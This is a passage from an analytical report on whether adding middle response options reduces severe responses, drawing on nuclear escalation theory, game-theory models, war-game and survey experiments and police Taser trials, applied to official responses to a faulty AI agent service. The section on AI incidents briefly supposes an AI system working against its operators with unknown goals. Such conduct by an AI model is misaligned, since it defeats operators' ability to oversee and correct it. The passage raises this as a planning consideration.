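Recent writers have made the ladder more specific. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the Alexander Hamilton Society suggests first striking the invasion fleet, then air bases, then nuclear-capable missiles, while sparing China's long-range missile silos and defence ministry. *Escaping Paralysis* (2024), an article in *Security Studies*, explains that such plans need clear boundaries because a state that relies on limited responses wants its opponent to know which level of conflict they are in. One such boundary is to leave the opponent's strategic nuclear forces alone.

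The proposed ladder for Taiwan shows how hard it is for one side to set these boundaries alone. Some Chinese missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. American planners might see an attack on them as the third of several measured steps, while Chinese commanders might think the United States had begun to disarm them. In *Nuclear Deterrence Reconsidered*, Rijntalder (2025) argues that gradual escalation works only if the enemy shares the attacker's logic or is more afraid of risk. Commanders can also tell that a nuclear weapon has been used much more easily than they can tell why.

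The political scientist Robert Jervis raised a deeper objection in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He criticised the belief that the United States needed a military advantage at each level of a nuclear war. Supporters of this belief, including Elbridge Colby, expect the side that would gain from the next step in escalation to have leverage over the other. Jervis thought such an advantage mattered much less when each country could destroy the other whatever happened at lower levels. He thought the outcome would depend mostly on which side was more willing to risk total war.

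He still saw a use for limited force. A state unwilling to start an all-out war might rationally take an action with, say, a 10 per cent chance of leading to one. If it was defending something it valued highly, its opponent might find the same risk intolerable. On this view, a small strike is frightening because no one can be sure of controlling what follows. Kissinger saw the difficulty, since he wanted both to make the Soviets think the situation might get out of hand and to persuade them not to let that happen.

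The claim that options help leaders control a war is in tension with the claim that they coerce an enemy through fear, because a ladder that made escalation perfectly safe would remove most of the fear.

### Would anyone still be in control?

In 1981 the Australian strategist Desmond Ball published *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?*, the most influential attack on the idea of a controlled nuclear war. Part of his case was that the radars, satellites, command posts and communications a limited war depends on are vulnerable even when nobody aims at them. Ball expected communications to begin failing fairly early. Strikes would then become less precise and less coordinated, and the two governments would find it harder to agree on terms.

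Ball's other arguments were political. The governments might be fighting for different things, they would make decisions in different ways, and nuclear attacks would create enormous domestic pressure. He thought some of these problems were so basic that controlling a nuclear war might be impossible. He also thought leaders who understood this would be deterred from starting one, however selective their options were.

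Costlow considers this inconsistent, because if fear of uncontrolled escalation holds leaders back before the first nuclear weapon is used, it should also hold them back afterward, when the danger is more vivid. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made a similar argument in a 1977 paper. General Richard Yudkin of the Air Force conceded in 1969 that a limited strike would increase the pressure for an all-out attack, but he expected the pressure against one to remain stronger on both sides.

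This is a good answer to the claim that leaders would inevitably want to escalate. It doesn't answer Ball's technical argument, because frightened leaders still need a way to reach their own forces and the enemy. Costlow explicitly assumes that both sides keep control of their weapons, but the Pentagon's studies of American command centres, described in the previous section, gave little reason to assume this in the early 1970s. At the breakfast meeting, the deputy defence secretary, William Clements, warned that the forces were not flexible enough for the new policy and that Nixon shouldn't think he would have these options just because he approved them.

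Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, accepted much of the sceptics' case and still wanted the options. In January 1981 he told Congress that he was "highly skeptical" that a limited exchange could stop short of all-out war, but that giving up the attempt to limit it would be a serious failure of duty. His position is easier to defend as guidance for a president already in a nuclear war than for one deciding whether to start one.

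In the best-known war game on the question, a Pentagon exercise in June 1983 called Proud Prophet, the American side tried to halt a Soviet advance in Europe by using a low-yield nuclear weapon. The Soviet side responded with massive retaliation, according to Rijntalder, whose brief account relies on a 2012 book by the strategist Paul Bracken. Bracken reports that the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs secretly took part. The government has released only a heavily redacted record of the exercise, so outsiders cannot check why the players chose as they did.

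Rijntalder adds that most of the limited-war scenarios that RAND and the Pentagon gamed between the 1960s and the 1980s ended in total nuclear war. These games are a reason not to be confident that graded options would limit a war, but they don't show how often a real limited strike would have escalated. Americans played the Soviet leaders and may have been acting out American beliefs about Soviet doctrine, and the players did not face death if they guessed wrong.

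### July 1914: a case against rigid plans

Strategists have had to draw their evidence from real wars on those fought before nuclear weapons existed or on conflicts in which none were used. Those who favour graded options often point to the outbreak of the First World War.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its general staff assumed that Russia, with its huge territory and fewer railways, would take about six weeks to field its full army. Germany therefore planned to send seven of its eight armies west, defeat France quickly through Belgium, and then move troops east by rail. The timetable left no room for a long pause between mobilising and fighting, because troops had to seize Liège within days so that the armies behind them could pass. Each day Germany waited while Russia mobilised also used up part of the six weeks.

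Russia's plans were rigid in another way. After Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to mobilise only the four military districts that faced Austria-Hungary. This middle option was meant to put pressure on Vienna without threatening Berlin. The generals objected that they had no workable plan for it and that it would disrupt the railways if they needed a general mobilisation later. On 29 July the tsar approved general mobilisation, then changed the order to a partial one that night after a telegram from the German emperor. The next day his ministers and generals persuaded him to change it back. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and declared war on 1 August.

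That same day the emperor, Wilhelm II, received a mistaken report that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The general staff had stopped updating its separate plan for an eastern campaign in 1913, so it had no current plan for the less severe response the emperor wanted.

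The historian A. J. P. Taylor made railway timetables central to his explanation of the outbreak of war in *War by Timetable* (1969). Others think this understates the politicians' responsibility. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders had deliberately risked a European war, and in later work that they had wanted one. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), argued that leaders on both sides understood that general mobilisation meant war, and that the Russians ordered it because they had come to think war was unavoidable. The German chancellor could have understood this without knowing about the plan to seize Liège.

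Even a better Russian middle option would probably not have kept the peace. On 29 July, before the tsar had settled on general mobilisation, Germany warned that further Russian military measures would force it to mobilise. A partial mobilisation still threatened Germany's ally, whatever Sazonov meant by it. The case shows that rigid plans can remove choices and shorten the time for diplomacy, but not that leaders with more choices would have avoided the war, especially if some of them were willing to fight it.

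### North Vietnam: a case against graduated pressure

In late 1964 President Johnson's advisers wanted North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs favoured fast, heavy bombing of 94 targets. Civilian officials preferred gradually increasing pressure with offers to talk, partly because a sudden assault might bring China into the war. The civilians' approach prevailed, and the bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, began on 2 March 1965.

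The first strikes hit an ammunition depot and a naval base in the southern part of North Vietnam. Later strikes moved north and added bridges and railways. Each extension was meant to warn the leaders in Hanoi that more valuable targets would be next. At first, the bombers largely spared the industry around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, so that the government would have something left to protect. Johnson offered unconditional discussions and development aid in April, and halted the bombing for several days in May and for 37 days from that December to give the government a chance to respond. In June 1966, American aircraft attacked oil depots near Hanoi and Haiphong, and in 1967 they bombed power stations and the country's main ironworks.

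Hanoi did not respond as planned. The day after Johnson's offer, Prime Minister Pham Van Dong set out terms that included an American withdrawal. The government moved people and factories out of the cities, stored oil at small dispersed sites, organised large repair crews and built up its air defences with Soviet and Chinese help. It also used the pauses to repair roads and move supplies. By American estimates, it sent about 35,000 troops south in 1965 and 90,000 in 1966. That summer, scientists working for the Pentagon found that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South.

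The American commitment grew as well. On 8 March 1965, six days after Rolling Thunder began, Marines landed at Da Nang to protect an air base used in the bombing. By the end of the year the United States had about 184,000 troops in South Vietnam. The bombing contributed to this growth by creating a need for troops to guard the bases, though another cause was that the South Vietnamese government was losing the ground war. Each time a step failed to change Hanoi's mind, the failure was also used to argue for the next step.

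Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who oversaw the bombing campaign as commander in the Pacific, blamed its failure on its slow pace, which he said gave the North time to adapt. The political scientist Robert Pape disagreed in *Bombing to Win* (1996), arguing that the insurgency needed so few supplies from the North that faster bombing in those years would have failed too. If Pape is right, Vietnam is evidence against expecting air attacks to coerce this opponent, and weaker evidence about the choice between gradual and sudden force.

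Hanoi's leaders probably understood the basic threat, since American officials had told them publicly and through intermediaries that worse would follow. But they wanted to unify the country and would accept far greater losses than Washington had expected. This fits Jervis's argument about willingness to run risks. The United States had the stronger forces at almost every level of escalation, yet Elbridge Colby acknowledges that fear of Chinese or Soviet intervention kept it from using them decisively.

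The bombing campaign failed to make Hanoi stop, but its limits may have helped keep the war from spreading, which was one of the reasons for choosing them. China sent anti-aircraft units and engineers to North Vietnam but, unlike in Korea, did not send an army to fight the Americans. Nobody can show that restraint in the bombing was the reason.

Eight years later, at their Pentagon breakfast, Kissinger and Schlesinger discussed how fast to escalate. Kissinger described two theories: escalate slowly, or "take a big jump at once". He thought the United States had frightened the Soviets during the Jordan crisis of 1970 by sending in forces at a reckless rate. Schlesinger preferred the big jump for conventional forces and the slow approach for nuclear ones. That distinction makes sense if the aim is to impress an opponent while leaving him something to lose, but neither man had an example of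 it working with nuclear weapons.

### What the case for options depends on

A graded response is most likely to limit a conflict by persuasion when three conditions hold.

1. **The opponent can read the signal.** He has to see both that a strike is limited and what he must do to avoid another. William Colby's proposal to explain the policy beforehand would have helped, but the State Department's Seymour Weiss pointed out that whatever officials told the Soviets could cause trouble with allies and the American public.
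2. **The opponent wants to stop.** He must prefer the terms on offer to the risk of going on. A clear signal will not help if he values his aim more than what the other side is threatening to destroy.
3. **The opponent has time to decide.** His leaders have to survive, find out what happened, talk to each other and control their forces. This is why the NSSM 169 group wanted to spare enemy command centres.

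Costlow lists similar conditions. Both sides must believe that a nuclear war can stay limited, prefer a limited war to an unlimited one, and sense that the other may think the same. He treats control of the weapons as a separate assumption, but it matters as much as the rest. Even when all the conditions hold, a leader may miscalculate. The conditions can also conflict, because an opponent given time to reconsider can use it to prepare, as Hanoi did.

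The conditions apply to attempts to change an opponent's mind. The invented AI incident involves a faulty software update, so there is no opponent to persuade. Officials might restrict a few functions simply because that does less damage than suspending the service. Neither the nuclear strategists' theory of signals nor their failures in signalling is a reason for or against that choice.

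## When does adding a middle option lead to fewer severe responses?

Officials who restrict a few functions of a faulty AI service may still end up suspending all of it, even with no opponent to persuade, because the restriction fails or because one step makes the next easier. Whether a graded menu leads to fewer severe responses depends on how often officials choose a middle option instead of a severe one, how often they choose it instead of a milder one, and how often a middle response later turns into a severe one.

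### A simple count

This example uses invented numbers. Officials with a fixed procedure face 100 incidents. They use the severe response in 20 and do nothing in the other 80. Now suppose they face the same incidents with a middle option added.

- *d* is the number of incidents that move down from the severe response to the middle one (substitution down).
- *u* is the number that move up from no response to the middle one (substitution up).
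- *q* is the chance that a middle response later becomes severe.

Call the original number of severe responses *S*. With the menu, officials go straight to the severe response in *S* − *d* incidents. They use the middle option in *d* + *u* incidents, and *q*(*d* + *u*) of those later become severe. The new total is

*S* − *d* + *q*(*d* + *u*).

This is smaller than *S* only if *q*(*d* + *u*) is smaller than *d*, which means that

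*q* < *d* / (*d* + *u*).

Suppose 12 incidents move down and 30 move up. The limit is 12/42, or about 0.29.

| | No response | Middle response only | Severe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Menu, *q* = 0.1 | 50 | 37.8 | 12.2 |
| Menu, *q* = 0.4 | 50 | 25.2 | 24.8 |

The same set of response options reduces severe responses by more than a third if one in ten middle responses becomes severe, but increases them by about a quarter if four in ten do.

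In this example, officials choose the middle option in 60 per cent of the incidents that would have drawn a severe response, and in only 37.5 per cent of those that would have drawn no response. More incidents still move up than down, because four times as many would have drawn no response as a severe one. Where officials rarely use the severe response, a slight change in their willingness to act on minor incidents can therefore outweigh a large change in how they treat major ones.

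The chance *q* is an average over two groups that probably differ, because incidents that would have drawn a suspension tend to look worse from the start. If half of the 12 become severe but only a tenth of the 30 do, nine of the 42 become severe. The average is then about 0.21, which is below the limit, and the total falls to 17.

The count also depends on how each incident would have ended under the fixed procedure. If officials would have ignored a problem on Monday and then suspended the service on Wednesday, the incident counts as one of the original 20. Experiments can estimate *d* and *u* by offering the middle option to only some participants.

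### When doing nothing would have been the mistake

A menu that produces more severe responses may still be the better plan. In the unfavourable case, where *q* is 0.4, suppose that a severe response costs customers $100 million and a middle response costs them $5 million. The menu adds 4.8 severe responses, costing $480 million, and 42 middle ones, costing $210 million, for a total of $690 million. If acting in ten of the 30 incidents that moved up prevents serious harm that officials would otherwise have allowed, the menu is worth the extra cost as long as that harm would have averaged more than $69 million per incident.

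The incidents that moved down can weaken this result. If the milder response fails in two of them, allowing equally large harm that a suspension would have stopped, the menu prevents harm in a net total of only eight incidents. The harm would then have to average about $86 million.

Even in the favourable case, the menu can cost more than it saves. At *q* = 0.1 it avoids 7.8 severe responses and saves $780 million. But the 42 middle responses would use up that saving if all 30 incidents that moved up were harmless glitches and each middle response cost more than about $19 million. A restriction that stays in force for years could easily cost that much.

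A high *q* does not necessarily mean that officials are overreacting. They may restrict a service, learn from the restriction that the fault is worse than they thought, and then rightly suspend the service.

### Powell's limited strikes

The count assumes 100 incidents whatever plan officials have, but an opponent who knows the plan may cause more or fewer, depending on what he expects to happen to him. Game theorists work out what each side would do given what it expects of the other. Formal models of this kind mostly came after the nuclear strategies they analyse. In *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, O'Neill (1990) calls it a myth that game theory shaped those strategies, and finds hardly any real game models of international strategy before the later 1960s.

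Most earlier formal work on nuclear crises concerned brinkmanship, in which each state tries to frighten the other by raising the risk of unlimited war. Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, modelled Schelling's alternative, in which a state inflicts limited damage and threatens more. In the model, two states in a dispute move in turn. Each knows its own resolve, roughly how much it would suffer to get its way, but is unsure of the other's. On its turn, a state can give in, or it can do some limited damage and leave the next decision to the other. O'Neill explains that each time a state stays in the contest, its opponent raises its estimate of that state's resolve.

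Powell found that states prefer relatively small options, and that smaller options may make a nuclear exchange more likely. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a government thinks a limited strike has an even chance of making its opponent give in. Otherwise the opponent hits back equally hard and the government concedes. Striking is worthwhile if the government values what is in dispute more than it fears the damage from one reply. Let that value vary evenly from 0 to 10 across many crises:

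| Size of the only available strike | Share of crises in which the government strikes | Average damage from first strikes, per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

Every reduction in size makes a strike more likely. Reducing the size from 8 to 5 also increases the average damage, because the extra strikes add more damage than the smaller size removes. The average damage is lower than with the largest strikes only when strikes are very small. These figures are invented and leave out the most interesting part of Powell's model, in which each side's beliefs change as the contest goes on. A small strike may also persuade the opponent less, since a government with little at stake could be willing to launch one too.

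In the count, smaller strikes increase *u*. They could still be worthwhile if they deterred enough challenges. Powell also found that uncertainty about the other side can strengthen deterrence considerably. O'Neill doubted that governments could carry out such schemes. He noted that few researchers had checked how opponents received signals of resolve, and that those who had, including one who studied Vietnam, found no support for elaborate displays of force.

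### All-or-nothing and flexible defences

Marc Kilgour, a mathematician, and Frank Zagare, a political scientist, studied a game in which a defender can respond at two levels. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, describe the moves:

1. The challenger leaves things as they are or makes a demand.
2. The defender gives in, responds in kind or escalates.
3. If the defender responded in kind, the challenger can stop there, which leaves a limited conflict, or escalate. If the defender escalated, the challenger backs down or fights an all-out war.
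4. If the challenger escalated after a response in kind, the defender backs down or fights an all-out war.

A player's threat is credible if the other side believes the player would rather carry it out than give in. An all-or-nothing defender can credibly threaten all-out war but nothing smaller. Kilgour and Zagare's example is President Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation, which relied on the threat of a huge nuclear response. A flexible defender is also willing to fight a limited conflict.

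They assign scores to the outcomes to show what the middle option does. Suppose the challenger is willing to fight an all-out war and both sides know each other's preferences. The all-or-nothing defender gets 50 for giving in, 40 for a limited conflict and 30 for all-out war, so it would give in. Knowing this, the challenger makes the demand.

A flexible defender gets 60 from a limited conflict, so it would respond in kind. The challenger would then get 40 by stopping or 25 by escalating to all-out war. Both are worse than the 60 it gets by making no demand, so the middle option prevents the challenge without anyone using it.

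But suppose the defender would fight a limited conflict and back down from an all-out one. If the defender responded in kind, the challenger could escalate and would win. The defender foresees this, so it gives in at the start. A credible middle option helps against this challenger only if the severe option is also credible.

When the players in this game know each other's preferences, they never fight a limited conflict. Kilgour and Zagare therefore let each side be unsure whether the other's threats are credible. A limited conflict remains impossible if the defender is all-or-nothing. If the challenger is certain that the defender will respond in kind, a limited conflict is possible but very unlikely, because the challenger often escalates, believing that the defender won't follow.

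Limited conflicts are most likely when the challenger is unsure about the middle option. The challenger makes a demand expecting the defender to give in, is surprised by a limited response, and stops because it now expects the defender to match any escalation. Kilgour and Zagare see this pattern in the Cuban missile crisis and the Gulf War.

These results give only modest support to graded options. In *Modeling Flexible Response* (2009), Zagare and Kilgour describe a policy without a lower-level threat as weak. But in *Assessing Competing Defense Postures* (1995), they had found that forces for a limited war add little to the overall stability of deterrence. They also explained that their assumptions overstated the likelihood of a limited response by ignoring the advantage of escalating first.

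For any set of beliefs, the model has between two and six stable patterns of behaviour, in which neither side would gain by changing its own plan, so it doesn't predict a single outcome. In the 2007 example, a limited conflict is possible in eight of the 14 main patterns but is certain to stay limited in only one.

### How long the response lasts, and whether it works

Two recent works on conflicts between nuclear states help explain what might raise or lower *q*, which the simple count takes as given.

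Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, an article in *International Organization*, studied wars that neither side means to turn nuclear but that may do so through an accident or a misunderstanding. A defender decides how heavily to arm, a challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender then gives way or fights. Schram assumes that the danger accumulates with time, and that evenly matched armies fight for longer. If *p* is the defender's chance of winning, the fighting ends conventionally at a rate of α/*p*(1 − *p*), where α is a constant, and turns nuclear at a fixed rate *n*. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

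*n* / [*n* + α/*p*(1 − *p*)].

With *n* at 0.4 and α at 1, values chosen for illustration, that chance is about 9 per cent when the sides are even and 3.5 per cent when the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A government that wants to avoid nuclear war may therefore do better with a large, quick operation than with a restrained one that drags on. Schram suggests this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully.

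In the count, *q* therefore grows for as long as a middle response continues. Suppose a restriction on an AI service has a 5 per cent chance each week of becoming a full suspension. The cumulative chance is about 26 per cent after six weeks and 30 per cent after seven, just over the limit of 0.29 in the earlier example. The same menu would reduce severe responses if restrictions usually ended within a month, but increase them if restrictions usually lasted two months.

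Schram's result depends on time being the main source of danger. If a heavy first blow itself risks provoking a nuclear reply, speed may not make up for that risk, and Schram leaves that case to later research. The nuclear risk can deter a challenger, but it can also make a defender less willing to fight, so the defender needs stronger conventional forces to make its threat believable.

*Threading the Needle*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines when a nuclear state can force another to back down by threatening a limited conventional attack. According to the article, the threatening state needs an operation that can succeed while staying limited in area, targets, size and duration. It also needs nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so that its opponent has good reason not to escalate. The author identified 13 such threats since 1958. Five worked,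 and all five met both conditions.

In the Kargil War of 1999, Pakistani soldiers had occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India's leaders ordered their forces to retake the posts without crossing the line, first with infantry alone and then with air strikes as well. The early assaults failed, and in late May India came closest to widening the war. Its troops began to win in June, and on 4 July Pakistan announced that it would withdraw. After an attack on India's parliament in 2001, India mobilised against Pakistan again, but this time it had no limited operation that was likely to succeed, and Pakistan did not meet India's main demands.

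This suggests that a middle option is most likely to lead to a severe one when it doesn't work. India kept to its limits while it was winning, and might have dropped them if it had kept losing. But the evidence is thin. The author decided which operations counted as effective, several of the 13 threats are from the same crises, and two are from the war in Ukraine, which was still going on. American pressure also helped to end the Kargil War, since Pakistan's prime minister had flown to Washington for help and faced fighting on without American sympathy. And the article measures whether threats succeed, not whether having such options makes wars rarer.

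### What an AI incident may change

All these models assume an opponent who weighs possible gains against possible losses. The players may not know how determined the other side is, but they do know the possible outcomes and roughly how the other side might value them. A menu cannot deter or encourage a software bug, so for accidents the simple count is a better guide than the games. The points about duration and effectiveness still apply, because a restriction that quickly stops agents from copying passwords leaves less time for the problem to spread and gives officials less reason to respond more severely.

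A criminal or a rival government fits the games better, if officials can tell which one they are facing. If an AI system is working against its operators, officials may not know its goals. They would then have no basis for estimating whether it sees a restriction as a loss, or whether the threat of full suspension would give it a reason to stop.

Kilgour and Zagare also assume that the two sides take turns and that both know when someone has crossed the line between a limited response and a severe one. In the agent-service case, officials may need hours to find out what the agents have done, and the agents may act thousands of times before officials finish a meeting. Each side in the games is also a single decision-maker, but in the agent-service case the company may restrict its service when a hospital has already disconnected itself and the agency is still deciding.

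The severe response also hurts a different party. In Kilgour and Zagare's game, a challenger stops at a limited conflict because all-out war would hurt it badly, but a worldwide suspension mainly hurts the service's customers. A thief who has already copied the passwords loses little if the agents stop running, so the threat of suspension gives him hardly any reason to stop at the middle tier.

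## What happens in experiments when people are given more options?

The closest experimental test of substitution used a war game and a survey about nuclear weapons, not AI incidents. Adding smaller weapons made no clear difference in the war game. In the survey, it roughly doubled the share of people who recommended using some nuclear weapon, but fewer people recommended the largest kind.

### A war game with and without smaller weapons

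In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used an online game called SIGNAL. Three players each run an invented country on a map of hexagons. They compete over five rounds to build towns and bases, gather resources and avoid losing territory. Two of the countries, Green and Purple, have nuclear weapons. The third, Orange, has only conventional forces but slightly better access to resources.

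Each round begins with signalling, when players place tokens where they might act and lay cards face down for the actions they are considering. The back of a card shows whether it is a building project, a conventional operation or a nuclear weapon, but not which weapon or target. Players then take turns in random order and decide which of these cards to use. At the end of the round they collect income and check that they can support their population.

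In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six hexagons. In the other 216, they also had a precise low-yield weapon that destroyed a single hexagon and an electromagnetic pulse weapon that disabled the infrastructure on a hexagon. The pulse weapon made up just under 4 per cent of nuclear use, so the experiment mostly tests the low-yield weapon.

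The smaller weapons had almost no measurable effect on whether anyone used a nuclear weapon. Players used one in about 73 per cent of games with or without the smaller kinds. The coefficient, which measures the change in the logarithm of the odds, was 0.021, with a standard error of 0.218. That standard error is large enough that the true figure with smaller weapons could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 81 per cent, so the result rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

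Players knew which round was the last and could attack in it without fear of a reply. When Reddie and Goldblum left that round out, players used nuclear weapons in about 61 per cent of games without smaller weapons and 66 per cent of games with them, a difference that could still be due to chance. Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023) present a further analysis of the same game in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*. Among games that included conflict, those with smaller weapons generally escalated faster, though they call this finding preliminary and inconclusive.

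Players rarely used the smaller nuclear weapons without also using a high-yield one in the same game. The published coefficients imply that players used some nuclear weapon in 158 of the 216 games with the full set, and a high-yield one in 149 of those. They used only the smaller kinds in about nine games. That figure is approximate because two counts that should be identical in the other 209 games differ by three. The paper does not give the order in which players used the weapons, so this doesn't prove that small strikes led to large ones. Some players may have started with the largest weapon they had.

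### The same question in a survey

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, who advised the leader of an invented country through three crises. First a rival planned a military base in a neighbouring state, then an unknown attacker carried out a cyberattack, and finally the country faced a nuclear threat. Half the respondents could recommend only high-yield nuclear weapons. The other half could also recommend the two smaller kinds, and their rival had them too.

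An estimated 33 per cent of the group that had only high-yield nuclear weapons recommended using one. In the group given more options, an estimated 64 per cent recommended using a nuclear weapon of some kind, but only 20 per cent recommended a high-yield one. Both differences are statistically significant. These percentages are converted from log-odds, which are −0.722 for the group with only high-yield weapons. Having more options changes the log-odds by 1.316 for recommending any nuclear weapon and by −0.652 for recommending a high-yield one.

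| | Only high-yield weapons | Smaller weapons added |
|---|---|---|
| **Game:** any nuclear use | 73% (152 of 209) | 73% (158 of 216) |
| **Game:** high-yield use | 71% (149 of 209) | 69% (149 of 216) |
| **Survey:** any nuclear use recommended | 33% (34 of 104) | 64% (67 of 104) |
| **Survey:** high-yield use recommended | 33% (34 of 104) | 20% (21 of 104) |

The paper's text gives the first survey coefficient as 1.136, but its table gives 1.316. The table is almost certainly right, because only 1.316 fits the other statistics printed with it. With 1.136, the share of respondents with smaller weapons who recommended nuclear use would be 60 per cent instead of 64. The text also describes these respondents as about three times as likely to recommend nuclear use, which fits the odds for 1.136. With 1.316, the odds are about 3.7 times as high, though the share recommending nuclear use only doubled.

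With the larger menu, 13 fewer people in the survey recommended a high-yield weapon (substitution down), and 33 more recommended some nuclear weapon (substitution up). By the test in the previous section, the larger menu reduces severe responses only if the chance that a middle response later becomes severe is below 13/46, or about 0.28. The survey could not measure that chance, because it ended once people gave their advice. With so few respondents, the limit could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.54.

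The test is also hard to apply because respondents could recommend as many policies as they liked, so someone who ticked a low-yield strike might also have ticked diplomacy and preferred it. The second group also had three nuclear options to tick instead of one. Someone with a one-in-three chance of ticking each option at random would tick at least one of the three 70 per cent of the time, so part of the rise may come from the longer list. But random ticking would not explain why fewer people recommended the high-yield weapon.

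Reddie and Goldblum found a weaker effect when they looked at how respondents ranked their recommendations. When smaller weapons were available, the share who put a nuclear weapon among their top three rose from 28 to 47 per cent. The share who ranked one first rose from 9 to 15 per cent, which could be chance. Even with the smaller weapons, most respondents who put a nuclear weapon in their top three ranked something else first.

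### Why the game and the survey differ

One reason may be that the game left less room for an increase than the survey did. Players with only high-yield weapons already used them in nearly three quarters of games, while two thirds of survey respondents in the same position recommended no nuclear weapon.

SIGNAL players also had to spend a token to prepare a nuclear card and then face two rivals who could respond, whereas survey respondents only gave advice. A game offered more opportunities for a nuclear strike, since one strike by either armed player in any round was enough for the game to count.

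In both the survey and the game, the two armed countries always had the same kinds of weapon. Reinhardt and colleagues suggest that this balance may help explain why they found no effect, or that having nuclear weapons at all matters more than which kind. Neither experiment shows what happens when only one side gets more options.

Like the SIGNAL players, officials handling AI incidents would have to live with the results of their choices. But their starting point would probably be closer to the survey's, because they would suspend a widely used service in only a small share of incidents. In many of the remaining incidents, a milder option could replace doing nothing.

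### Cyberattacks and drones as milder options

In other war games, players more often chose milder options in place of stronger ones. Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024), in *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures*, put players in military disputes between evenly matched rivals. They randomly varied whether a cyberattack set off the crisis and whether players could respond with cyber operations of their own. Players who had cyber options escalated less because they used them in place of force. Players without them took more conventional military action, whether or not a cyberattack had set off the crisis.

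An earlier survey by Jensen and Valeriano gave a less clear result. *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019) reports how 2,993 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel responded to a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. Outside Russia, having cyber options did not seem to change whether people wanted to escalate. Among Russians, 53 per cent of those with cyber options chose to de-escalate, against 49 per cent of those without, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

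Cyber options did change how some Americans wanted to respond. Of those without cyber options, 110 recommended a show of military force, compared with 66 in groups of about the same size that had those options. They were substituting one moderate response for another, which is not the same as avoiding a war. The substitution could still matter in a crisis, since moving warships may frighten an opponent more than a cyber operation would.

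The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, criticised broader claims from this line of work, arguing that the earlier studies were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis. People may choose a cyberattack because they consider it mild, but the country they attack may not see it that way. An experiment that records only the first choice would count the attack as restraint.

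Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, instead studied how people respond to a loss. He asked American national security professionals to plan a reply after an enemy shot down a US military aircraft, and varied whether the aircraft had a crew. The professionals were more restrained when it was a drone. He also surveyed military officers, whose answers supported the finding. Russia behaved similarly in 2015. It took no visible action after Turkey shot down one of its drones, but launched air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels when Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later.

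Governments may also send drones on missions they would consider too dangerous for a crew. More missions mean more chances for a clash, but each loss may be less likely to start a larger fight. In the earlier count, *u* rises while *q* falls, so the overall effect could go either way. Lin-Greenberg's war games provide evidence only about *q*, because every game began with an aircraft already lost.

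### Police officers with Tasers

Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, tested an added option in real police encounters in the City of London, the capital's financial district. Between June 2016 and June 2017, they randomly assigned 400 shifts to include an officer carrying a Taser, an electroshock weapon, and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Officers with Tasers used force 48 per cent more often than officers on the shifts without them. Colleagues working alongside them without Tasers used it 19 per cent more often, and the rate across the whole police force was 23 per cent higher.

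Officers drew their Tasers only nine times and fired them twice in the whole year, according to the University of Cambridge, where the lead researcher worked. Most of the additional force was of other kinds, such as restraint and handcuffing. Officers were assaulted six times during Taser shifts and three times during the others.

Ariel and colleagues concluded that seeing a Taser made people more aggressive and that officers then responded with more force. Taser shifts had fewer complaints than other shifts (five against nine) and no increase in injuries to suspects, which the researchers took as a sign that the police were not starting the trouble. But the trial could not show what either side was thinking, and officers with a Taser may also have felt safer stepping into a confrontation. The researchers suggested hiding the Tasers from view. If another force tried this, it would help to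 separate the two explanations.

The Police Federation, which represents officers, objected that six assaults were too few to support the conclusion, according to PoliticsHome. It also pointed out that forces send officers with Tasers to more dangerous incidents. That could explain much of the 48 per cent, but it is a weaker explanation for the 23 per cent rise across the whole force, because changing which officer goes to an incident does not make the day's incidents more violent.

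British patrol officers do not usually carry guns, so the Taser was close to the most severe weapon on these shifts. The trial is therefore better evidence about adding a severe option than about adding a middle one. In Chicago, the Taser was a middle option because police already carried guns.

Until March 2010, Chicago's police department gave Tasers only to sergeants and training officers, but it then gave them to patrol officers too. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, found that Taser use rose sharply and at first replaced little of the other force officers used. After the department retrained its officers, Tasers replaced more of the other kinds of force, both milder and more severe. Fewer officers were injured, while the number of injured civilians did not change.

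Many police departments bought Tasers in large part to reduce shootings. In a follow-up, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019), Ba and Grogger found no fall in the use of guns. Shootings are rare, so a small reduction would have been hard to detect. Even so, the case shows that officers can use a new middle option often without using the severe one much less, and that training may change what the new option replaces.

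### How a list steers the choice

People's choices also depend on which other options are available. In a 1992 paper, *Choice in Context*, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky described an experiment with cameras. One group chose between a $170 model and a $240 model, and split evenly. When a second group could also choose a $470 model, 57 per cent took the $240 camera, and the rest divided about equally between the cheapest and the most expensive. The tendency to prefer an option when it falls in the middle is called the compromise effect.

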